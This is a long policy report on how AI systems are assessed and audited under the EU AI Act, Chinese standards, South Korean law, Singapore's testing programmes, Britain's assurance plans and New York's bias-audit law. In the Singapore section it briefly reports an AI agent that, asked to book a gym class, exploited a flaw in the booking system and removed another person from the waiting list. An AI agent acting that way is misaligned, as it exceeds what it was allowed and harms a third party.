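Before selling hiring software in the European Union, a vendor will have to check that the software complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act calls this check a conformity assessment. The vendor may do it alone, because the Act requires an outside body to take part only for certain kinds of AI. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed it to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that vendors were meant to follow were not ready.

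### From classification to CE marking

The vendor first has to work out whether its software is "high-risk", because only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the Act's current text, under which a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a regulated product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device. Or it may have one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as identifying faces, marking exams, scoring borrowers or filtering job applications.

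Software can be exempt from the second category if it does only a narrow task, such as converting CVs into a standard format. The vendor must write down its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the software in an EU database. The exemption doesn't cover software that profiles people, so a tool that scores applicants from 0 to 100 is high-risk. Vendors decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, though national authorities can ask to see their reasoning.

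The vendor then has to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and record how it did so in a technical file. For the hiring software, the file would describe where the training data came from, how the vendor tested for bias, how accurate the scores are and how a recruiter can overrule them. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and steps to find and reduce bias, but it sets no numerical threshold like the 80% rule, so a vendor that measured a ratio of 0.75 would have to decide whether that was good enough.

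Article 17 of the Act also requires the vendor to have a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for tasks such as testing, handling data, keeping records and reporting accidents.

The assessment comes next. Under the procedure called internal control, the vendor checks that its quality system satisfies Article 17, that the technical file shows the software meets the requirements, and that it designed the software, and will monitor it, as the file describes. Nobody outside the company takes part, and the Act doesn't require the people doing the check to be different from those who built the software.

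If the result is satisfactory, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years, registers the software and adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. A retailer can't tell from the letters alone whether the vendor checked its own work, but when an outside body has taken part, that body's identification number appears next to them.

After the sale, the vendor must collect information on how the software performs and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days and sooner for the worst ones. If the vendor substantially modifies the software, for example by replacing the underlying model, it has to repeat the assessment. If the software keeps learning after the sale, changes that the vendor planned and documented beforehand don't count as substantial modifications.

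The retailer has duties too, such as keeping logs and having competent people oversee the software, but it doesn't need a conformity assessment.

### Which systems need an outside assessor?

Notified bodies, which are testing or certification organisations that a national authority has designated, carry out outside assessments. A notified body examines both the quality system and the technical file. It can have full access to the training and testing data, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for the trained model, including its parameters. Its certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, with periodic audits during that time.

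| High-risk AI | Examples | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | Facial recognition, emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in any other case | The same | A notified body |
| All other uses in Annex III | Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring | The provider |
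| Products in Section A of Annex I | Medical devices, lifts, toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |
| Products in Section B of Annex I | Cars, aircraft, machinery | The law on that product decides, not the AI Act's procedures |

For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

The rules for products were controversial. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) showed that the original Act let a notified body approve some products without examining the maker's quality system. They considered this inadequate for AI, since a system may change with use or behave unpredictably, and a single inspection can't show how the company will respond. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a professional interest in outside assessment,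 but their argument is sound. They also warned that the proposed amendments would let an assessor approve some products on the quality system alone. The final law avoids this by requiring an assessment of the quality system while keeping the notified body's powers to examine data and run tests.

Under the AI Act, a product's AI is high-risk only if the law on that product requires an outside check, and most custom-made medical devices don't need one. Jacobs and colleagues point out that custom-made software could therefore inform life-or-death treatment decisions without counting as high-risk.

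### What following a harmonised standard achieves

The AI Act states in general terms what a system must achieve, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission requests these standards from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes them. The Commission's *General FAQ* says they set up the committee in June 2021 with experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

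Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a vendor following it meets the requirements it covers. For example, if a vendor has followed a cited standard on risk management and an official doubts its method, the official must show that the software still falls short of the Act. The standards are voluntary, so a vendor can also comply by using its own method, but it would have to justify that method.

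The Commission has cited one standard so far. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says that the rest are still in development and that the Commission has not requested any for general-purpose models.

The one citation is for EN 18286, on quality management. It was still a draft in October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, 2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the citation followed on 14 October. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" seems optimistic, because the standard is about how a company organises its work. The vendor could follow it without learning how much bias is too much or how to measure it. Standards on risk management, data quality,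 logging, human oversight and cybersecurity are among those still to come.

It is not entirely clear whether the presumption of conformity applies to EN 18286, the quality management standard. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself, but quality management is in Article 17. The 2026 amendments refer to a presumption for both parts of the Act, so officials probably intend EN 18286 to provide one.

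Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers an organisation's procedures, but a quality system under Article 17 has to ensure that the company complies with the Act, not just with its own limits. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could probably reuse its document controls and internal audits, but it would still need, for example, a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The certificate doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001.

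### Why the standards are late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took an unusual shortcut. National members normally comment on a draft during an "enquiry" and later vote formally on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if the enquiry goes well, they can skip the vote and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, but companies might have to follow a first version with faults that national members have already pointed out.

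The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the standard-setting process is. Faster drafting probably makes it harder for small charities and trade unions to take part, since they can't send staff to as many meetings as large companies can.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

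Missing standards were a large part of the reason, but the European Parliament and Council also blamed the late arrival of guidance and of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They said the delays had made compliance more expensive than expected. In *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, similarly describes a wish to give companies standards and guidelines before the requirements start.

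The Act never made standards a condition for selling hiring software. The vendor could have assessed its product in August 2026 without them, though it would have had to interpret words like "appropriate" by itself. Companies selling facial recognition had a worse problem, because they can't choose self-assessment without a full set of standards. They would all have needed notified bodies when few, if any, were available.

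The new dates don't depend on the standards being ready. Even if JTC 21 is late again, the duties will start in December 2027 unless legislators postpone them again. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" to fill gaps, and these give the same presumption of conformity.

The delay will have effects beyond the new deadline, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on sale by then. If the vendor launches its software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to retailers for years without an assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives vendors a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then avoid improving them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

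### How many notified bodies are there?

It is unclear how many notified bodies countries have designated under the AI Act, but the number is probably small. A country can't designate any until it has a notifying authority, and the deadline for having one was 2 August 2025. According to the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu, by 17 June 2026 only 9 of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, and six had designated neither.

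Some organisations are preparing to certify AI systems. In March 2026, the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first to be accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act, and BSI (2026) announced temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body. An accredited body still needs a national authority to designate it before it can issue certificates under the Act.

For AI in products, the EU can use existing assessors. Notified bodies that assess medical devices, for example, can assess the AI in them for now if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. That leaves the authorities about six months to process applications before the Act's product rules take effect.

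Legislators also wrote a list of codes so that each designation specifies what a notified body can assess. One code covers emotion recognition, another AI that processes images, and another "emerging" technologies, including AI agents. This is a sensible safeguard because a body that understands facial recognition may know little about agents. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometrics has codes, because no other use on that list needs a notified body.

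### Is self-assessment good enough?

Letting the hiring vendor assess itself has practical advantages. It knows the software better than an outsider, and can repeat the check quickly when it releases a new version. If every vendor in Annex III needed a notified body in December 2027, many might wait months for one, and small vendors would suffer most from the cost and delay. Notified bodies have long checked whether machines injure people, but they have much less experience checking whether software treats job applicants unfairly. The Act's drafters gave this inexperience as a reason for limiting outside assessment at first, and the Commission can later require it for other Annex III uses.

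A vendor that assesses its own system signs a declaration and is responsible for it. National authorities can demand the technical file and, under certain conditions, the training data and source code. A vendor that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

However, the vendor loses sales if it decides that its own software fails. The Act's requirements leave a lot to judgement, so a vendor could choose the most flattering test without being dishonest, as the warehouse example showed. A rejected applicant can't inspect the technical file. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control requires only a one-time check of the quality system, whereas a notified body would come back to see whether the company still follows it.

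Outside assessment also has weaknesses. The provider pays the notified body and usually chooses it, and a certificate can be wrong. The German firm TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker, while PIP was secretly filling implants with industrial silicone. Checking the implants would have been more useful than checking more paperwork.

Self-assessment seems defensible for hiring software if officials regularly pick products, read the files and rerun the tests. A vendor that expects an inspection will probably take more care. But this depends on national authorities, which many countries were late in setting up. Until those authorities have enough skilled staff, a CE marking on hiring software will mean little more than that the vendor believes it complied.

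### General-purpose models

The Act requires companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document them, but the models don't need a conformity assessment or a CE marking. For the most capable models, companies must also run evaluations and take measures to reduce "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois.

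The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models, as well as running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk in question, experience testing models and good information security. The company must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

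A company doesn't need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the company searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by making the job so unattractive that nobody suitable applies.

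These evaluators test the model. They don't have to check whether the company followed its own safety procedures, though an Illinois auditor will. The code asks for outside assurance about those procedures only where appropriate, which leaves much of the decision to the company.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so in another way. European Parliament Research notes that signing doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that.

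The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or by examining its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

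The office may struggle to use these powers often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. A team of that size could examine a few models closely, but could hardly keep up with every update from every large developer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

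The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office would supervise hiring software that OpenAI sold and based on its own model, while a national authority would normally supervise similar software that another company built on that model. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, where it would start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. For the systems it supervises, the office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors.

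## What have Britain, China and other countries put in place?

China usually requires a company to assess a chatbot's safety and file it with the government before offering it to the public. South Korea puts legal duties on providers of hiring software and other sensitive AI, but leaves certification voluntary. Singapore offers guides, free tools and a list of accredited testers to companies that want them. Britain is trying to create a profession of AI auditors. None of these four schemes requires a company to hire an outside auditor, whereas Illinois will from 2028.

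### Filing before release in China

The duty to file covers generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). A public chatbot would normally be covered, but software that scores a retailer's job applicants probably wouldn't be, because it doesn't generate content for the public.

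China's system grew out of 2022 rules on algorithms that recommend videos, news and products. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that providers of influential algorithms had to file them and carry out a security assessment. The rules for generative AI are similar. Under a 2024 technical document, available from the Emerging Technology Observatory as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the provider assesses its own service and submits a report when it files.

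A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model has a lighter duty. It registers with the local office of the internet regulator and shows users the model's name and number.

Companies in China had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025 as 748 and 435. Filed services grew by about two-thirds in ten months. The regulator's notice doesn't give the number of services that officials turned down, so the totals can't show how strict the review is.

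### China's pass marks

The main criteria are in a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble filing.

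Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, it has pass marks.

| What the assessor looks at | Minimum size of the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample of any size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
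| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 test questions | At least 90% free of 31 listed risks |

The first eight of the 31 risks are mostly political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination, and the others include breaches of copyright and privacy. The list doesn't name helping someone make a biological weapon, which worries American legislators, though a catch-all for content that the law prohibits would presumably cover it. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that China's standards for generative AI reflect its leaders' concerns about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. A careful and consistent audit against these criteria could still mainly serve censorship.

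The 90% mark also applies to all the answers together. The test bank needs only 50 questions on gender discrimination, so a chatbot could fail all of them, answer the other 1,950 acceptably and still score 97.5%.

The assessor needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The second set makes it harder for a company to pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

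For each requirement, an appendix lists the evidence to examine, the expected result and how to reach a verdict. To check data that a company collected from the web, for example, the assessor picks at least 1,000 items and looks for collection records, then picks another 100 and looks for anything the owner had forbidden others to collect. One failure makes the company non-compliant on that point, which is a much clearer standard than "substantially complied" in the Illinois law. Still, if 1% of the items came from websites that forbid collection, an assessor who checked 100 would find none of them 37% of the time.

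The appendix is only "for reference", so an assessor may use another method. Some requirements are also vague. For example, a company that uses foreign training data must combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the requirement sets no figure for this.

### Who does the testing in China?

The provider can do most of the assessment itself. The standard is meant for "third-party evaluation institutions" as well as providers and officials, but it doesn't require providers to hire one. After an important update, the company has to organise another assessment in-house. A company that assesses itself also writes its own test questions, so it could write easy ones. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

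Some standards apply specifically to outside testers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) covers measures and methods for testing large models. *Data security technology Data security assessment agency Competency requirements* (2025) covers the staff, premises, equipment and management that a data security assessor needs, so a firm could meet it without knowing how to judge a chatbot's answers.

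It isn't clear how closely companies follow any of this. CSET doubts that they will always heed the standards while rushing to release new models, and adds that China's standards body has often delayed publishing its texts. The regulator does act against products already on the market. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is more than ten times the number of filed services, so the filing system doesn't cover every product.

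The newsletter also reports that in July China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law. According to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), the agency said in November that China would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could fill a gap, because GB/T 45654 leaves most post-release checks to the provider.

### Legal duties and voluntary certificates in South Korea

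South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Shin & Kim lists recruitment and loan screening among the uses that can make an AI system "high-impact", so the hiring software would probably qualify.

The vendor would have to explain the software's results and main criteria, summarise its training data, have a plan to protect users, have people supervise the software, and document all this. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the vendor must "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before release. The law sets no pass mark for any of these duties, and a vendor that began the rights assessment but gave up might argue that it had complied.

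The Act deals with certification separately, in Article 30, whose heading the Korea Legislation Research Institute translates as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes this support as being for "self-verification and certification by AI-related organisations", so the government is encouraging certification rather than requiring it.

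When public bodies choose products with high-impact AI, they must give priority to those whose makers have assessed the effect on fundamental rights, as Shin & Kim explain. This may create some demand for checks, since vendors that want to sell to them have a commercial reason to do the assessment, though they may do it themselves.

South Korea's strictest check comes from its science ministry, which can investigate if the minister learns of a suspected violation or somebody complains. Unlike an audit, an investigation usually starts after something seems to have gone wrong. Companies that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Illinois also uses, have extra safety duties and must submit the results of their safety measures. These companies report on themselves, whereas in Illinois an outside auditor will check the work.

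The government has also tried to avoid making companies prove the same thing twice. Under the draft decree, a company that already met the safety standards for digital medical devices or electronic finance would need no further verification on those points, The Asia Business Daily reported. This is sensible if the older standards cover the AI. Meeting a rule that protects payments from hackers, for example, wouldn't show whether a lender's software treats borrowers fairly.

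### Singapore's testing programmes

Singapore has concentrated on product testing, which management-system certificates leave out. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the main programmes and gives away testing software.

Between February and May 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Under the ground rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or about to be, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or used it. The testers examined the finished application and not just the language model inside it. A good model can still give bad answers if, say, a hospital connects it to an outdated list of drug doses.

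People checked the output of 12 of these 17 applications, and only five served customers or the public, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025). The testers most often looked at accuracy, followed by risks such as harmful content and unfair bias.

The main lesson was that risks depend heavily on industry, language, culture and organisation. An invented answer might be a nuisance on a staff helpdesk but dangerous in a clinic. The official announcement, carried by PR Newswire, said it was hard to narrow the risks down to a set of tests for one situation, and recommended involving subject experts throughout. The organisers also found that they needed people at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*.

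A permanent "sandbox" followed in July 2025. By May 2026 the total had reached 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 countries or territories, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This seems to include the original 17, since the latest group had 13. The new applications included an AI agent for hiring, a chatbot that helps junior doctors find treatment guidelines, and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

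Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish how they tested but not the scores. They can keep regulators out, and they don't receive a certificate. A parent could find out that a firm called AIDX had tested the children's chatbot, but not necessarily how well the chatbot did. Confidentiality probably persuades more companies to take part, and the published methods may help other testers. But these exercises do little for outside readers, whom accountants treat as central to an audit.

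Testers start from a voluntary guide that covers invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and malicious prompts. They may depart from it, but the foundation asks them to explain why.

In October 2026 IMDA launched a second guide, for AI agents. Testers using it examine the steps an agent took as well as the final result. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an Australian case in which an agent that was asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester would have found this in the logs, but could have missed it by checking only whether the agent had finished the job.

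On the same day, the foundation named the first five firms in its AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says firms must show technical competence, a relevant track record, sound finances and enough staff and equipment. They must also commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do, so a firm that is good at testing chatbots for leaks may not be accredited to test agents.

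The published criteria don't mention independence from the client, so the programme is a better check on a tester's competence than on its impartiality.

### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan for a market in AI assurance, and doesn't require anyone to buy an audit. The government valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and said it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. The number of firms depends on the definition, with the minister's foreword giving 524 companies operating in Britain and the introduction giving 161 assurance firms based there.

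In its roadmap, the British government admitted that the quality of AI auditors' work was unclear. Certificates for individual auditors existed, but none came from a body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

Officials considered three ways to help customers recognise a good AI audit. A retailer that wants its hiring software checked for bias, for example, could look for a qualified person if AI auditing were a profession, as accounting is. Process certification would let it look for an approved method of testing for bias, and accreditation would let it look for an approved firm.

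The government chose to start with the profession. It thought that approving methods now might imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to improve them. Auditors also combine methods differently for each client. Approval can also be slow. In a 2021 survey about a well-known scheme for cybersecurity products, certification took six months to a year on average. There were too few standards to accredit firms against.

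A profession also needs agreed methods. An examiner can hardly ask candidates how to test an AI agent properly if nobody has agreed on the answer. The plan begins with a code of ethics and a broad list of skills, which are easier to write. That order seems reasonable, and qualified people can adapt as methods change, but for some years customers may learn more from the qualification about an auditor's general knowledge than about the quality of a particular audit.

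The British government launched the AI Assurance Consortium in June 2026, nine months after its AI assurance roadmap. BCS, the professional body for people in computing, leads the consortium. The trade group techUK runs its industry advisory group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year the consortium is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up a skills framework and list the information that auditors need from their clients. A professional certificate or register would come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

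Another member is the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the laboratory is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. The centre could be the most useful part of the plan, because it might supply the agreed methods that the profession lacks.

Britain has also funded experiments. A competition that ended in March 2025 gave more than £500,000 to four teams working on bias in health care, recruitment, finance and universities. A new £11 million fund will support ways of checking highly capable AI. Its first round was due in spring 2026 but may have been delayed, since techUK's *One year on*, the programme for a summit marking the roadmap's anniversary, still describes the fund as opening for applications.

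### India, Japan, Canada and Australia

The table gives official documents from four more countries, with the year each first appeared.

| Country | Document | What it covers | Who checks | Compulsory? | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Telecommunication Engineering Centre's standard on fairness assessment (2023) | Testing AI systems for bias and rating their fairness | The developer or an independent auditor | No | Audit method |
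| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business (2024) and the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide to red-teaming (2024) | How companies should manage AI, and how to attack a system to find its weaknesses | The company, with outside help if it wants | No | Criteria and a test method |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Federal departments' systems that make or support decisions about people | The department, with expert review of systems that could have larger effects | Yes, for the departments it covers | Criteria, with some rules on reviewers |
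| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption (2025) | Six practices, including testing and human control | The organisation | No | Criteria |

Canada's directive is unusual because the government applied it to itself. A department must complete an impact assessment before it starts using a system, and publish the results. The directive places no such duty on private companies that use the same software.

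### How the approaches compare

| | Subject of the check | Criteria | Who checks | Compulsory? | Kinds of standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI services for the public | GB/T 45654, with pass marks | The provider, before it files with the government; outside testers are optional | Yes, for services that could influence opinion | Criteria and methods; competence rules for data security assessors only |
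| South Korea | High-impact AI and the largest models | Duties in the AI Basic Act | The provider; the ministry can investigate | The duties are, but certification isn't | Criteria |
| Singapore | Generative AI applications and agents | Voluntary guides, adapted to each application | An outside tester | No | Criteria, test methods and accreditation of testers |
| Britain | Whatever the client wants checked | Mostly international standards | Any firm the client chooses | No | No auditor requirements yet; a code of ethics and skills framework are in progress |

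In China, providers do much of the pre-release assessment themselves, though it is often described as state testing. The state sets the pass marks and requires companies to file with it. This covers companies that would never volunteer, and different providers at least have to meet the same pass marks. The assessments would be more convincing if someone independent chose the test questions.

Singapore has the most complete set of standards of the four, although each part is new and none is binding. Its weakness is that companies choose whether to take part, so a firm that suspects its chatbot gives children bad advice can stay away. The 30 applications so far are therefore a poor guide to how well AI in general would do.

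A private market like Britain's can respond quickly when a client needs an unusual audit, such as one of a system that marks exams in Welsh. But the client pays, sets the scope and decides who sees the report. A profession could make auditors more willing to resist a client, provided that it can expel those who give in. Britain hasn't yet decided whether its profession will have that power.

Britain's and China's approaches could be combined. A government could set the criteria and make the check compulsory, as China does, but require companies to use the kind of qualified outsider Britain hopes to train. This would cause delays. Chinese companies filed 133 services in September and October. If each had needed two weeks of an outside team's time, about 30 teams would have been busy for the whole two months.

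### Would one country accept another's audit?

Mutual recognition means countries accept checks done under one another's rules. Without it, a vendor that sells the same hiring software in Singapore, Seoul and London might pay for three audits. Efforts to achieve it for AI are at an early stage.

Singapore has matched its 11 principles for governing AI to NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and a voluntary code from the G7's Hiroshima Process, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. A company can use the comparison to avoid collecting the same evidence twice, but the comparison doesn't oblige a customer or regulator abroad to accept a Singaporean test.

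Test results are particularly hard to transfer. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that when government AI safety institutes from several countries tested models together, they found that small differences in method could have a large effect on the results. For example, one laboratory might give a model a single attempt at each question, while another gives the same model five attempts at the same questions and counts the best. Both could report their scores honestly, but a regulator who compared them would be misled.

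Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmark tests and red-teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore says in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* that the aim is to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The proposal would standardise audit methods, which could do more for mutual recognition than another list of principles.

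IECEE, an older international system for testing electrical equipment, could also serve as an example. It lets a manufacturer use one laboratory's results to get certificates in many countries. It planned to set up a task force on certifying AI, according to slides from a Chinese standards institute published by SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards. A kettle is much easier to certify than an AI system, though, because it doesn't change after the test and should boil water the same way everywhere.

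Certificates for management systems will probably be the first to gain acceptance abroad. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation services in many countries already accept one another's decisions in other fields. The British government hopes that this will help British firms sell abroad. But these certificates cover how a company manages AI, so a Korean regulator, for example, could learn little from one about a particular piece of hiring software.

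Shared criteria could also suit some countries poorly. Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) argues that people in rich countries developed most AI assurance, and that its tests reflect their values and ideas of risk. A bias audit designed in America might compare results by race and sex but ignore caste, a serious omission in India. Language causes similar problems. The testing firm Vulcan tested a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. An English-only test could have missed faults that staff would meet every day.

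## What have compulsory and official audits found?

Compulsory and official audits are better evidence of how AI performs than voluntary ones, which a company with a weak product can avoid. New York City has enforced a law on bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, the European Union makes the largest online platforms hire auditors every year, and national audit offices have examined the algorithms that governments use. These audits have found many faults. But New York's law leaves employers a lot of room to avoid an audit, and European auditors have graded similar situations quite differently.

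### What New York's bias audit contains

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

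The audit can be quite small. The enforcing agency's guide, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out the minimum. The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women, and then the impact ratios. The auditor normally uses records of real applicants but may use test data if there are too few. The city sets no requirements for test data. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and must not guess the sex or race of people who didn't state it. The auditor doesn't have to check for bias by age or disability, or find out whether people with higher scores do the job better.

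*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. This can hide a disparity at the pass mark that recruiters use. For example, the hiring software gave 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women at least 70 points, the recruiters' pass mark, which is a ratio of 0.70. If 510 of the men and 490 of the women scored above the median, the bias audit would correctly report a ratio of 0.96.

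The city sets no minimum ratio either. Its guide says the law doesn't require any specific action in response to the results, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws would still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a lawsuit.

New York City doesn't approve auditors. They must be impartial, and may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or distribute the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), a report by the auditor BABL AI, mentions the "current absence of generally accepted standards" for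 auditing algorithms.

### Why a missing audit may be legal

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

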